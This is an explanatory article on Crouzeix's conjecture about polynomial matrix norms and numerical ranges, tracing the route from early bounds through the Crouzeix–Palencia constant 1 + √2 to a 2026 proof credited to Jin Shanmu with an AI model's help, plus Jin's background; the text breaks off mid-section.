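# The proof of Crouzeix's conjecture by Jin Shanmu and GPT-5.6 Sol

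## What Crouzeix's conjecture says and who proved it

Crouzeix's conjecture, in matrix analysis, limits how large a matrix can become when one applies a polynomial to it. The French mathematician Michel Crouzeix conjectured in 2004 that the norm of the resulting matrix is at most twice the largest absolute value the polynomial takes on the original matrix's numerical range, a convex region of the complex plane. Jin Shanmu, a neurosurgery resident and postdoctoral researcher at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, proved it in a preprint dated 27 July 2026. The key argument came from the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Crouzeix's Conjecture*. The model produced it during an unattended run of about sixteen hours, according to *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix's Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?*, an essay for mathematicians from Washington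 University in St. Louis. Eight days after Jin's preprint, Lorist and Schwenninger (2026) gave a second proof in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture*. Yicai Global (2026) reported on 14 August that Crouzeix had checked Jin's manuscript and believed it correct.

### Polynomials, norms and eigenvalues

A square matrix A with n rows and n columns turns each vector x of n complex numbers into another such vector, Ax. One can multiply A by itself and add up the powers, so A can stand in a polynomial where the variable z would stand. If p(z) = c₀ + c₁z + … + cₘzᵐ, then

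p(A) = c₀I + c₁A + … + cₘAᵐ,

where I is the identity matrix, which sends every vector to itself. The result is again an n-by-n matrix. Such matrices turn up wherever a calculation applies A over and over. The power Aᵏ describes a linear system after k steps, and many iterative methods for large systems of linear equations build their approximate solutions out of polynomials in A.

In the conjecture, the size of p(A) is its operator norm. The length ‖x‖ of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of its entries. The operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, that is, the maximum of ‖Ax‖ over all x of length 1. If multiplying by Aᵏ advances the state of a system by k steps, then ‖Aᵏ‖ is the largest factor by which the state can grow in those k steps.

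Computing ‖p(A)‖ directly requires forming p(A), so an estimate that uses only the values of p at complex numbers is often preferable. The eigenvalues of A give a lower bound. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. It follows that p(A)v = p(λ)v, so ‖p(A)‖ is at least |p(λ)| for every eigenvalue λ.

In the other direction, the eigenvalues give no bound. Let J be the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which sends the vector (a, b) to (b, 0). Its only eigenvalue is 0, so the largest |p(λ)| for p(z) = z is 0. But J sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), a vector of the same length, and ‖J‖ = 1. Multiplying J by a million leaves 0 as the only eigenvalue but raises the norm to a million.

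One might blame the repeated eigenvalue, since J has too few eigenvectors to make up a basis. When A has n distinct eigenvalues, one can write A = SΛS⁻¹, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ and the eigenvectors as the columns of S. Then p(A) = S p(Λ) S⁻¹, and

‖p(A)‖ ≤ ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ · max |p(λ)|.

This bound is correct, but the factor ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ depends on the matrix and grows without limit as the eigenvectors come closer to being parallel. Jin's preprint, *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (2026), gives a family of examples. For a number ε between 0 and 1, the matrix has rows (ε, 2√(1 − ε²)) and (0, −ε), so it has two distinct eigenvalues, ε and −ε. Its norm is 1 + √(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01 the norm is almost exactly 2, about 200 times the size of either eigenvalue, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

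### The numerical range

What the eigenvalues leave out is how A acts on all the vectors that are not eigenvectors. The numerical range brings those in. To define it one needs the adjoint: A* is the matrix one gets by swapping rows with columns and replacing each entry by its complex conjugate. Applied to a column vector x, the same operation gives a row vector x*, and x*y is the inner product of x and y, which is 0 when the two are perpendicular. The numerical range of A is the set

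W(A) = { x*Ax : ‖x‖ = 1 }.

For a unit vector x, the number x*Ax is the component of Ax in the direction of x. If x is an eigenvector, this component is the eigenvalue, so W(A) contains every eigenvalue of A. W(A) is also closed and bounded, and it is convex, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Its convexity is not obvious from the definition and is known as the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem.

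A matrix M is Hermitian if it equals its own adjoint. Then x*Mx is always a real number, so the numerical range of M is an interval of the real line. A Hermitian matrix M is positive semidefinite if x*Mx is never negative, which is the matrix counterpart of a number being at least 0.

Jin's proof relies on a second description of W(A), which uses convexity and positive semidefinite matrices. A closed convex region is the intersection of the half-planes that contain it, so W(A) is determined by which half-planes contain it. Take the vertical line through a real number c. The real part of x*Ax equals x*Hx, where H = (A + A*)/2, so W(A) lies on or to the left of that line exactly when cI − H is positive semidefinite. Multiplying A by a complex number of absolute value 1 rotates W(A), so the same test works for lines in every other direction. W(A) is therefore described by a family of positive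 semidefinite matrices, one for each tangent line.

### The inequality

Crouzeix's conjecture, now a theorem, is that every square complex matrix A and every polynomial p satisfy

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max { |p(z)| : z in W(A) }.

The left side involves a matrix, while the right side involves only the values of an ordinary function on a region of the plane. The factor 2 is the same for all polynomials and for matrices of all sizes. Jin proved the same inequality for every function that is holomorphic (complex-differentiable) on a neighbourhood of W(A), including the exponential function and many others that are not polynomials.

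In the simple case p(z) = z, we have p(A) = A, and the inequality bounds ‖A‖ by the constant times the distance from 0 to the farthest point of W(A).

A matrix A is normal if AA* = A*A. Such a matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If a unit vector x has coefficients x₁, …, xₙ in a basis of unit eigenvectors, then x*Ax is the average of the eigenvalues with weights |x₁|², …, |xₙ|². The numerical range W(A) is therefore the convex hull of the eigenvalues, the smallest convex region that contains them, as Weisstein notes in *Numerical Range*. For example, the matrix with 1 and i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the segment from 1 to i as its range. The farthest point of a convex hull from 0 is always a corner, which here is an eigenvalue. Since ‖A‖ is also the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, the ratio of ‖A‖ to the distance from 0 to that point is exactly 1. For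 any other polynomial p, ‖p(A)‖ is the largest |p(λ)| among the eigenvalues λ, which all lie in W(A), so the ratio of ‖p(A)‖ to the largest value of |p| on W(A) is at most 1, well within the conjectured bound of 2.

For a unit vector x = (a, b), the matrix J gives Jx = (b, 0), so x*Jx is b times the conjugate of a. Its absolute value is |a||b|, which is at most 1/2 because |a|² + |b|² = 1, with equality when |a| = |b| = 1/√2. Changing the phases of a and b rotates the value through every angle, so W(J) is the closed disk of radius 1/2 around 0. The norm of J is 1, twice the largest absolute value in W(J), so no constant below 2 can hold for all matrices. Crouzeix's conjecture was that the constant 2 holds for every matrix and every polynomial.

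A matrix between these extremes is T, with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6). It is the member of Jin's family with ε = 0.6, and its eigenvalues are 0.6 and −0.6. A unit vector has the form (cos θ, e^{iφ} sin θ), apart from a common phase that does not affect the result, and for it

x*Tx = 0.6 cos 2θ + 0.8 sin 2θ · e^{iφ}.

As θ and φ vary, the point (u, v, w) = (cos 2θ, sin 2θ cos φ, sin 2θ sin φ) covers the unit sphere. The real part of x*Tx is 0.6u + 0.8v and the imaginary part is 0.8w. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the real part is the point's coordinate along an axis perpendicular to the w-axis, so the pair (real part, w) fills a unit disk. Shrinking that disk vertically by a factor of 0.8 gives W(T), an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.8. Its foci are at ±√(1 − 0.64) = ±0.6, which are the eigenvalues of T.

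The half-plane test gives the same result. For T and c = 1, the matrix cI − H has rows (0.4, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6). Its determinant is 0 and its diagonal entries are positive, so it is positive semidefinite but not positive definite, and the vertical line through 1 touches the ellipse. The vector (2, 1)/√5 produces the point of contact.

T sends the unit vector (1, 3)/√10 to 1.8 times the unit vector (3, −1)/√10. T stretches no unit vector more, since T*T has eigenvalues 3.24 and 0.04 and the norm is the square root of the larger. So ‖T‖ = 1.8, and since the point of W(T) farthest from 0 lies at distance 1, the ratio is 1.8. The vectors (1, 3) and (3, −1) are perpendicular, just as J sends (0, 1) to the perpendicular vector (1, 0). In both cases the most stretched vector contributes 0 to the numerical range, because x*Ax keeps only the part of Ax that points along x. A matrix's norm can therefore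 be larger than the absolute value of every point in its numerical range.

As ε goes to 0 in Jin's family, the farthest point of the ellipse stays at distance 1 while the norm 1 + √(1 − ε²) tends to 2. Matrices with distinct eigenvalues can therefore come arbitrarily close to the ratio 2, although J itself has a repeated eigenvalue.

### Where the difficulty lies

For p(z) = z the inequality has a short proof. The matrix A equals H + iG, where H = (A + A*)/2 and G = (A − A*)/(2i) are Hermitian. The norm of a Hermitian matrix is the largest absolute value in its numerical range. For a unit vector x, x*Hx and x*Gx are the real and imaginary parts of x*Ax, so neither ‖H‖ nor ‖G‖ exceeds the distance from 0 to the farthest point of W(A). The triangle inequality gives ‖A‖ ≤ ‖H‖ + ‖G‖, so ‖A‖ is at most twice that distance.

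It would be natural to run this argument on p(A) in place of A. What comes out is a bound by twice the largest absolute value on W(p(A)), the numerical range of the new matrix, and the conjecture is about the values of p on W(A). These can differ, and in the wrong direction. The matrix 2J, which Looi (2026), in *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three*, uses to show that 2 is sharp, has the closed unit disk as its range. Let p(z) = 1 + 4z − z². On the unit disk |p(z)| is at most √20, about 4.47, with the maximum at z = i and z = −i. Because J² = 0, the matrix p(2J) is I + 8J, and its numerical range is the disk of radius 4 around the point 1, which reaches out to 5. The short argument gives ‖p(2J)‖ ≤ 10, and the conjecture demands about 8.94. (The true norm is 4 + √17, about 8.12.)

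The ratio also depends heavily on the polynomial. For T, it is 1.8 when p(z) = z but 0.36 when p(z) = z², because T² is 0.36 times the identity matrix and the maximum of |z²| on the ellipse is 1. A proof of the conjecture has to bound the ratio for the worst polynomial for each matrix, and in general nobody knows in advance which polynomial that is.

### Spectral sets and a constant for every dimension

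A region X that contains the eigenvalues of A is a K-spectral set for A if ‖f(A)‖ is at most K times the largest |f(z)| on X for every rational function f (a quotient of two polynomials) with no poles in X. In these terms, Jin's theorem is that the numerical range is a 2-spectral set, and the preprint takes its title from this.

The classical result of this kind is von Neumann's inequality: if ‖A‖ ≤ 1, the unit disk is a 1-spectral set for A. Georgia Corbett, introducing the conjecture at Washington University in St. Louis' *Szego Seminar* while it was still open, started from this inequality and asked which other sets containing the eigenvalues could replace the disk. A smaller region makes the maximum of |f| smaller but may require a larger K. For example, the matrix T has norm 1.8, so after rescaling, von Neumann's inequality applies to the disk of radius 1.8 and bounds ‖T¹⁰‖ by 1.8¹⁰,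 about 357. The numerical range of T lies inside the unit disk, so Jin's theorem gives the bound 2. Both bounds are far above the actual value of about 0.006, but only the one from the numerical range rules out unbounded growth, because it is 2 for every power of T.

Much of the theorem's value comes from K being the same for matrices of every size. Matrices in applied work often stand for something infinite. For instance, to solve a differential equation on a computer, one replaces it with a matrix on a grid of points, and a finer grid means a larger matrix. If K grew with the size of the matrix, refining the grid would weaken the estimate.

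Because the constant is the same for matrices of every size, the bound also holds for operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. If p has degree m and x is a unit vector, then p(A)x is a combination of the vectors x, Ax, …, Aᵐx, which span a space of dimension at most m + 1. In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin restricts A to that space and projects the results back into it. This gives a matrix whose numerical range lies inside W(A), so the finite theorem applies with the factor 2. If the constant depended on the size of the matrix, this argument would give a constant that depends on the degree of the polynomial, which would be of little use for functions that one can only approximate by polynomials of higher and higher degree.

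It was not clear at first that any single constant would work for matrices of every size. Crouzeix found the first one, 11.08, and later lowered it with César Palencia to 1 + √2, about 2.414 (*On the abstract approach to spectral constants*, 2026).

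## Why the best bound stood at 1 + √2 for nine years

When Crouzeix stated his conjecture in 2004, he had a proof for 2-by-2 matrices. For each such matrix A, he found an explicit formula for the largest value of ‖p(A)‖ among polynomials p with |p| ≤ 1 on W(A) (Malman, Mashreghi and colleagues, *On the Crouzeix ratio for N × N matrices*, 2024). Mathematicians now call this value the Crouzeix ratio of A, and its maximum over 2-by-2 matrices is exactly 2.

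Okubo and Ando proved in 1975 that if W(A) lies in a disk, then that disk is a 2-spectral set for A. Crouzeix's inequality therefore holds for matrices of any size whose numerical range is a disk. Their proof used dilation theory, which treats a matrix as one block of a better-behaved operator on a larger space, and it depends on the region being a disk.

### Settled classes and numerical searches

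Over the next two decades mathematicians proved the constant 2 for one class of matrices after another. In the summary of their 2017 workshop on the conjecture, Mark Embree, Anne Greenbaum and Michael Overton listed the cases known by then, including normal matrices, matrices whose numerical range is a disk, matrices that satisfy a quadratic equation, and 3-by-3 matrices with some power equal to 0. A report from BIRS, the mathematics research station in Banff, adds the matrices aI + DP, where D is diagonal and P permutes the basis vectors. Daeshik Choi proved the bound for these matrices in 2013, and Crouzeix and Greenbaum gave another proof in *A New Proof that the Numerical Range is a Complete 2-Spectral Set* (2025). *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* also cites a 2018 proof for tridiagonal 3-by-3 matrices whose numerical range is an ellipse centred at an eigenvalue.

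None of this work gave a method for an arbitrary matrix. According to the BIRS report, Crouzeix showed in 2003 that for an n-by-n matrix the largest norm occurs at a function of the form B(ω(z)). Here ω is a conformal map from the interior of W(A) onto the unit disk, and B is a Blaschke product, a product of fewer than n simple fractions that each map the disk onto itself. For a given matrix this leaves at most n − 1 zeros of B to find, but usually neither the zeros nor ω has a usable formula.

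Computer searches for a counterexample found none. In *Local Minimizers of the Crouzeix Ratio*, Overton (2021) worked with the reciprocal ratio, the maximum of |p| on W(A) divided by ‖p(A)‖, which is never below 0.5 if the conjecture is true. Such a search can settle in a local minimum, so Overton started from widely scattered random points. He found many local minima between 0.5 and 1, but the lowest was always 0.5. In *Numerical bounds on the Crouzeix ratio for a class of matrices*, Crouzeix, Greenbaum and Li (2023) obtained numerical bounds of at most 2 for a family of matrices with 1 everywhere above the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In November 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reported a search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve search programs. The search covered matrices of various sizes and matched the ratio 2 without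 exceeding it.

These searches made the conjecture very credible. But a search can only produce lower bounds for the constant, and proving an upper bound for all matrices required a different kind of argument.

### Averaging over a curve

The survey *Spectral Sets* (2013) dates to 1972 the conjecture that the numerical range is always a K-spectral set for some finite K. Bernard and François Delyon proved it in 1999, with a constant that depends on the shape of the region:

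K = (2π · diam² / area)³ + 3,

where diam is the largest distance between two points of W(A). For a disk this comes to 515. For the ellipse W(T) of the previous section, with half-axes 1 and 0.8, it is 1003. It grows without limit as the region gets thinner, so it gives no single number for all matrices. What lasted was the Delyons' technique, the double-layer calculus, which all the later general bounds share.

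Draw a smooth convex curve around W(A), call the region inside it Ω, and take a function f that is holomorphic on a neighbourhood of Ω and its boundary, with |f| ≤ 1 there. At each point σ of the curve let n(σ) be the outward normal, written as a complex number of absolute value 1. Cauchy's integral formula recovers a holomorphic function inside a curve from its values on the curve, and it also works with a matrix in place of the inside point:

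f(A) = (1/2π) ∫ f(σ) n(σ)(σI − A)⁻¹ ds,

where ds is arc length. So f(A) is a weighted sum of the boundary values of f, with matrices as weights. Putting f = 1 shows that the weights add up to I. If they were positive semidefinite, f(A) would be a true average and its norm could not exceed 1. In general they are not even Hermitian.

The remedy is to add to each weight its own adjoint. With Re M = (M + M*)/2, the new weight is

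P(σ) = (1/π) Re( n(σ)(σI − A)⁻¹ ).

This matrix is positive semidefinite because W(A) lies on one side of every tangent line to the curve. Fix σ, write n for n(σ) and n̄ for its complex conjugate, and let Z = σI − A. By the half-plane test, W(A) lies on the inner side of the tangent at σ exactly when n̄Z + nZ* is positive semidefinite. Multiplying n̄Z + nZ* by Z⁻¹ on the left and (Z⁻¹)* on the right keeps it positive semidefinite and gives nZ⁻¹ + n̄(Z⁻¹)*, which equals 2πP(σ).

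For the matrix T, we can check this by hand at σ = 1, where the vertical tangent touches the ellipse and n = 1. There πP(1) has rows (2.5, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.625), so it is positive semidefinite with determinant 0, as I − H was in the half-plane test for the same line.

The total mass of the weights is 2I, since the original weights add up to I and so do their adjoints. Crouzeix and Palencia (2017), in *The numerical range as a spectral set*, give a geometric reason in the scalar case. When A is a single number z inside the curve, the weight of a short piece of the curve is the angle it spans as seen from z, divided by π. The whole curve spans an angle of 2π, so the total is 2.

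Halving the weights gives a true average,

Φ(f) = ½ ∫ f(σ) P(σ) ds.

The weights are now positive semidefinite with sum I, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied at each σ, gives ‖Φ(f)‖ ≤ 1.

### The companion term

Adding the adjoints has a price. The first half of P(σ) returns f(A), and the second half contributes a new matrix:

2Φ(f) = f(A) + g(A)*,  where g(z) = (1/2πi) ∫ f̄(σ)/(σ − z) dσ

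and f̄(σ) is the complex conjugate of f(σ). The function g is again holomorphic in Ω. The matrix g(A)* is the companion term. Since ‖Φ(f)‖ ≤ 1, the sum satisfies

‖f(A) + g(A)*‖ ≤ 2.

The conjectured constant already appears here, but it bounds the sum, and Crouzeix's conjecture is about f(A) alone.

When Ω is the unit disk, the companion term is easy to find because g is the constant f̄(0). If f(0) = 0, the term vanishes and ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2, which Berger and Stampfli proved in 1967 using dilation theory. If f(0) is not 0, the triangle inequality gives only a bound of 3, and lowering this to 2 requires the theorem of Okubo and Ando.

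When the region is not a disk, g varies. For T, the integral can be taken over the boundary of the ellipse W(T) itself, since the eigenvalues of T lie inside it. With f(z) = z, the integral gives g(z) = z/9, so the companion term is T*/9. Adding this term barely changes the norm, which is 1.8 for T and about 1.82 for T + T*/9. The difficulty is proving that the companion term can never cancel much of a large f(A), since the sum could then satisfy its bound even though f(A) was large.

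In *Remarks on the Crouzeix–Palencia proof*, Ransford and Schwenninger (2017) compare how successive proofs dealt with this. The Delyons showed that on the boundary one can recover f from the sum of f and the conjugate of g, and they estimated how much the recovery magnifies errors. Their constant depends on the shape of the region because that estimate does. Crouzeix (2007) bounded the companion term directly. Lorist and Schwenninger state that its norm is at most 9.08 for every region, so the triangle inequality gives 2 + 9.08 = 11.08. The calculation was long and technical, and nobody lowered the bound of 11.08 for ten years.

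### The proof of 1 + √2

Crouzeix and Palencia stopped trying to bound the matrix g(A) and instead showed that the function g satisfies |g| ≤ 1 on Ω whenever |f| ≤ 1.

The bound on g again comes from an angle. By the scalar form of the double-layer identity, for a point z inside Ω, g(z) + f̄(z) is the sum of the boundary values of f̄, each multiplied by its weight as seen from z, with total weight 2. As z approaches a boundary point σ₀, one unit of weight stays spread along the curve, because a smooth convex curve fills only half a turn when seen from σ₀. The other unit gathers at σ₀ and contributes f̄(σ₀), which cancels the limit of f̄(z) on the other side. Convexity keeps the remaining weights nonnegative, so g(σ₀) is an ordinary average of values of f̄ and its absolute value is at most 1. The same bound holds inside Ω because a holomorphic function takes its largest absolute value on the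 boundary.

The rest is algebra. The shortest version is due to Ransford and Schwenninger. Let f be extremal, which means that |f| ≤ 1 on Ω and no other function with this property gives a larger norm, and let κ = ‖f(A)‖. Write F = f(A), G = g(A) and S = F + G*. Then ‖S‖ ≤ 2 and F* = S* − G, and substituting for the first F* in the product FF*FF* gives

FF*FF* = FS*FF* − FGFF*.

The left side has norm κ⁴, because FF* is Hermitian with norm κ². The first term on the right has norm at most κ · 2 · κ · κ = 2κ³. In the second term, F and G are both functions of the same matrix A, so FGF is the function f·g·f applied to A. That function is at most 1 in absolute value on Ω, and since f is extremal, ‖FGF‖ ≤ κ. The remaining factor F* brings the second term to at most κ². Therefore

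κ⁴ ≤ 2κ³ + κ².

Dividing by κ² gives κ² ≤ 2κ + 1, or (κ − 1)² ≤ 2, and so κ ≤ 1 + √2.

The argument uses a product of four factors because a shorter one gives a weaker bound. With FF* alone, the same steps give κ² ≤ 2κ + κ, which yields only the constant 3. A longer product does not improve the bound. Six factors give κ⁶ ≤ 2κ⁵ + κ⁴, which is equivalent to the inequality from four factors.

### The 2017 workshop

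Crouzeix and Palencia proved this bound about six months before the American Institute of Mathematics held its 2017 workshop in San Jose, California. Their manuscript is dated 3 February 2017, and a University of Regina seminar notice for a talk on 17 February describes the proof as two weeks old. The workshop ran from 31 July to 4 August. Its organisers wrote that the new bound had motivated it, and Crouzeix and Palencia gave the opening talks to explain their proof. Some press reports in 2026 wrongly placed the result at the workshop. According to *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, leading experts got the constant down to 2.414 there after a week of hard work.

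The note by Ransford and Schwenninger, one of the early results of the week, gave the short proof and showed that the argument could not give a bound better than 1 + √2.

### Why the argument stops there

The algebra above uses the numerical range only to ensure that each f has a partner g with |g| ≤ max |f| on Ω and ‖f(A) + g(A)*‖ ≤ 2 max |f|. Ransford and Schwenninger stated the argument as a lemma for any bounded open set Ω containing the eigenvalues, and then found a case where the lemma's bound is exact.

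Their matrix M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and 0. For Ω they took two separate disks of radius 1/4, one around each eigenvalue. A function f on Ω can take unrelated values on the two disks, and f(M) has rows (f(1), f(1) − f(0)) and (0, f(0)). They chose the partner function g to equal −f̄(0) on the disk around 0 and −f̄(1) on the disk around 1. Then f(M) + g(M)* is f(1) − f(0) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its norm is at most 2 max |f|. Both conditions hold. But if f is −1 around 0 and 1 around 1, then f(M) has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and its norm is exactly 1 + √2.

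This example does not contradict Crouzeix's conjecture, because W(M) is convex and contains both eigenvalues, so it cannot fit inside two separate disks. But it does show that rearranging the algebra cannot bring the constant below 1 + √2 without further information about g. Ransford and Schwenninger noted that the partner of the constant function 1 is 1 itself in the double-layer calculus, but −1 in their example. They asked whether requiring the partner of 1 to be 1, together with the way g depends on f, would lower the constant to 2.

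One can locate the missing information more exactly by following a single vector. Let x be a unit vector that F stretches by the full factor κ. Then

κ² = x*F*Fx = x*S*Fx − x*GFx ≤ 2κ − m,

where m is the real part of x*GFx. If m is never negative, κ ≤ 2 and the conjecture follows. Otherwise one needs a lower bound for m. Since F*Fx = κ²x, any function h with |h| ≤ 1 on Ω satisfies

|x*h(A)x| = |(Fx)*(fh)(A)x| / κ² ≤ κ · κ / κ² = 1.

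With h = fg, this gives m ≥ −1, and the bound is again 1 + √2. The gap between 2 and 1 + √2 exists only because m could be negative.

Crouzeix and Palencia had noticed that their proof gives the constant 2 for any f whose values stay in a 90-degree sector with its corner at 0, in which case fg has nonnegative real part. Lorist and Schwenninger cite a recent proof that m ≥ 0 for every 2-by-2 matrix when Ω is the interior of W(A). They also note that m is negative for some 3-by-3 matrices, so a proof for all sizes has to allow for negative m.

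### Smaller constants for each shape and each size

Two further papers lowered the bound slightly, but neither found a smaller constant that holds for all matrices. The first is *Double-layer potentials, configuration constants and applications to numerical ranges* by Malman, Mashreghi and colleagues (2024, published in a journal in 2025). It uses the known fact that, for an extremal function, Fx is perpendicular to x if κ > 1. One can therefore subtract any constant c from g without changing x*GFx, because the difference is c·x*Fx = 0. The bound then depends on how far the values of g spread out rather than on their size. If they all lie in a disk of radius r around c, the inequality becomes κ² ≤ 2κ + r.

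Malman and colleagues define a(W) as the largest such radius that any f with |f| ≤ 1 can produce on the region W, taking the smallest disk that holds the values of g each time. The resulting bound is

κ ≤ 1 + √(1 + a(W)).

On a disk, g is constant, so a(W) = 0 and the bound is 2. This recovers the theorem of Okubo and Ando, including the case f(0) ≠ 0, which the triangle inequality could not cover. *Some Extensions of the Crouzeix-Palencia Result* (2017), by Caldwell, Greenbaum and Li, had already given a new proof of that theorem using related ideas. Malman and colleagues proved that a(W) is less than 1 for every convex region with interior points, so no single matrix or operator attains 1 + √2.

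For an ellipse with half-axes a and b, they replaced a(W) by an explicit upper estimate, (2/π) arctan(½|b/a − a/b|). This gives a bound of 2.07 for the ellipse of T and 2.37 for an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. The bound approaches 1 + √2 as the ellipse flattens.

Flat regions keep the method from working in general. One example is the quadrilateral with corners 1, −1, εi and −εi for a small ε. Its angle at the corner 1 is very narrow, and the boundary average there puts nearly all its weight on the corner itself, so g(1) is close to f̄(1). The same happens at −1. A function with f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = −1 therefore has a partner g whose values spread almost as widely as possible. Malman and colleagues computed that a(W) is at least 1 − 4ε/π, so at ε = 0.01 the method cannot give a bound below 2.409. This is a weakness of the estimate, and matrices with such a numerical range may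 have much smaller ratios. The method also falls short of 2 on rounder regions, since a(W) = 0 only for disks and the bound stays above 2 for any other shape.

The second improvement applies to matrices of a fixed size. In *On the Crouzeix ratio for N × N matrices*, Malman and colleagues proved that for each N there is a constant C_N, strictly below 1 + √2, that works for all N-by-N matrices. The strict inequality was already known for each individual matrix, but the Crouzeix ratio does not change continuously with the matrix, so one cannot simply assume that some N-by-N matrix attains the largest ratio. Their example of a jump in the ratio is a 3-by-3 matrix made of the number 1 and a separate block αJ, where J is the 2-by-2 matrix from the previous section. At α = 0 the matrix is diagonal and its ratio is 1. For every positive α, however small, the ratio is at least π/2, because the numerical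 range fits in a strip of height α and a function bounded by 1 on such a thin strip can be very steep at 0.

They handled the jumps by induction. The jumps cause trouble only near matrices that have an eigenvalue on the boundary of the numerical range and are not multiples of I. Such a matrix splits into smaller blocks, and the previous step of the induction gives a bound for each block.

This argument shows that C_N exists but does not give its value. Even for 3-by-3 matrices, the paper gives no explicit bound below 1 + √2. It also does not rule out that C_N approaches 1 + √2 as N grows, in which case the best constant for all sizes together would still be 1 + √2. Malman and colleagues ended by asking whether one could at least prove that the limit is smaller than 1 + √2. Both 2026 proofs answered this question by applying the double-layer identity to all the powers of f, where the earlier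 argument had used only f.

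## Jin Shanmu's route from geology to matrix analysis

Jin Shanmu, who posted the first of the two proofs, earned a first degree in geology and then a doctorate in medicine. Much of what is publicly known about Jin comes from correspondence with Alex Townsend of Cornell University and Anne Greenbaum of the University of Washington, two mathematicians who checked the proof. The most careful press account of Jin's background is the magazine China Newsweek's *协和医院医生，攻克22年数学难题* (2026), republished on the Chinese news portal 网易. Jin declined several interview requests from the magazine.

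### Geology, medicine and neurosurgery

Jin studied geology as an undergraduate at Peking University and then entered the "4+4" programme at Peking Union Medical College, according to China Newsweek. Like American medical schools, the programme takes people who have completed a four-year degree in another subject. It gives them four years of medical training, leading to a doctorate in medicine. Most Chinese doctors begin medical school straight after secondary school.

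Exact dates are harder to establish. IT之家 takes its dates from Baidu Baike, a user-edited online encyclopedia. By that account, Jin began the geology degree in 2016, joined a geological field trip to the Southern Alps in 2019, moved to the 4+4 programme in 2020 and became a postdoctoral researcher in neurosurgery in 2024. The source is weak, but the intervals fit two consecutive four-year courses.

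Jin is also a resident, a qualified doctor in specialist training, at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 wrongly called Jin an intern in the headline of its 网易 article, *困扰数学圈22年的难题，居然被协和实习医生解决了？* (2026).

### From the skull to the numerical range

Jin's research at the hospital concerned transcranial ultrasound, in which doctors send sound waves into the brain through the skull. Bone absorbs and bends the waves, and its thickness varies, so a focused beam can arrive blurred. Matrices come up naturally in such work. If an array of small emitters produces the sound, the pressure at each point behind the bone is roughly a weighted sum of the emitted signals, and the weights form a matrix. The press reports do not specify which calculation Jin was working on, but Jin told Townsend about first encountering matrix analysis in the ultrasound research.

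Jin then studied the subject alone and came across Crouzeix's conjecture. According to China Newsweek, the conjecture appealed to Jin because it is short to state and connects abstract operations on matrices with a shape in the plane. As far as these accounts show, it had no direct bearing on ultrasound.

In an e-mail to Townsend and Greenbaum, quoted in the 新智元 article on 网易, Jin reported having taken only the basic mathematics courses for science students and being self-taught beyond that. For a geology student, those courses would normally be calculus and some linear algebra, which would introduce eigenvalues but not the double-layer calculus. The 新智元 article is not reliable on every point (it places Townsend at the wrong university), but IT之家 reports the same description, which it attributes to an interview. Jin turned China Newsweek down, so the e-mail is the more likely source.

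### Was there "no advanced mathematics training"?

Sources describe Jin's mathematical background slightly differently. Yicai Global wrote that he had "no formal training in advanced mathematics". Townsend and Greenbaum, as quoted by the blogger Jason Kottke, wrote "no specialized training in mathematics". The essay from Washington University in St. Louis uses the milder phrase "relatively little formal mathematical training".

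All three are compatible with Jin's own account, but the word "formal" matters in the first. Without it, the phrase suggests a doctor who knew little mathematics and was lucky enough to ask a chatbot the right question. Townsend told China Newsweek that the proof had seemed, on first reading, to be the work of someone with systematic training in higher mathematics, and was surprised to learn otherwise. Crouzeix gave AI most of the credit for the breakthrough, but also stressed to the magazine that Jin understood the conjecture.

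In February 2026, more than five months before the proof, Jin posted a 33-page paper about one of the main tools for working on Crouzeix's conjecture.

### The February preprint

The paper appeared on Preprints.org, a free server that does not require peer review. Jin (2026), in *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel near the Numerical Range Boundary*, studied the matrix

Q(σ) = Re( n(σ)(σI − A)⁻¹ ),

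where σ is a point on a smooth convex curve around W(A) and n(σ) is the outward normal there. Apart from a factor of 1/π, this is exactly the boundary weight P(σ) of the double-layer calculus. The name in the title comes from the Poisson kernel, the classical weight for recovering a harmonic function inside a disk from its values on the circle.

Earlier authors, working with a fixed curve, had used the fact that Q(σ) is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above 0, whenever the curve runs strictly outside W(A). Jin let the curve shrink onto W(A) and asked whether the smallest eigenvalue stays above some fixed positive number. The question matters in practice because people who evaluate these integrals on a computer may want a smooth curve that fits W(A) closely.

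The answer is that it does not. Fix σ, write n for n(σ), and let Z = σI − A and H(n) = Re(n̄A). A short calculation gives

Z* Q(σ) Z = Re(n̄σ) I − H(n).

On the right, Re(n̄σ) measures how far the curve reaches in the direction n, and the largest eigenvalue of H(n) measures how far W(A) reaches in that direction. Jin calls the difference δ the support gap. It is the distance between the tangent to the curve at σ and the parallel tangent to W(A), and it is also the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix on the right. Undoing the multiplication by Z can change that eigenvalue only by a limited factor, so the smallest eigenvalue λ of Q(σ) satisfies

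δ / ‖Z‖² ≤ λ ≤ δ ‖Z⁻¹‖².

As the curve approaches W(A), δ goes to 0. If σ approaches a boundary point of W(A) that is not an eigenvalue of A, then ‖Z⁻¹‖ stays bounded, and λ must go to 0 in proportion to δ. Unless A is a multiple of the identity, W(A) has such boundary points, so no choice of curves avoids the problem.

Jin works this out for the 2-by-2 matrix J, whose numerical range is the disk of radius 1/2. On a circle of radius r around that disk,

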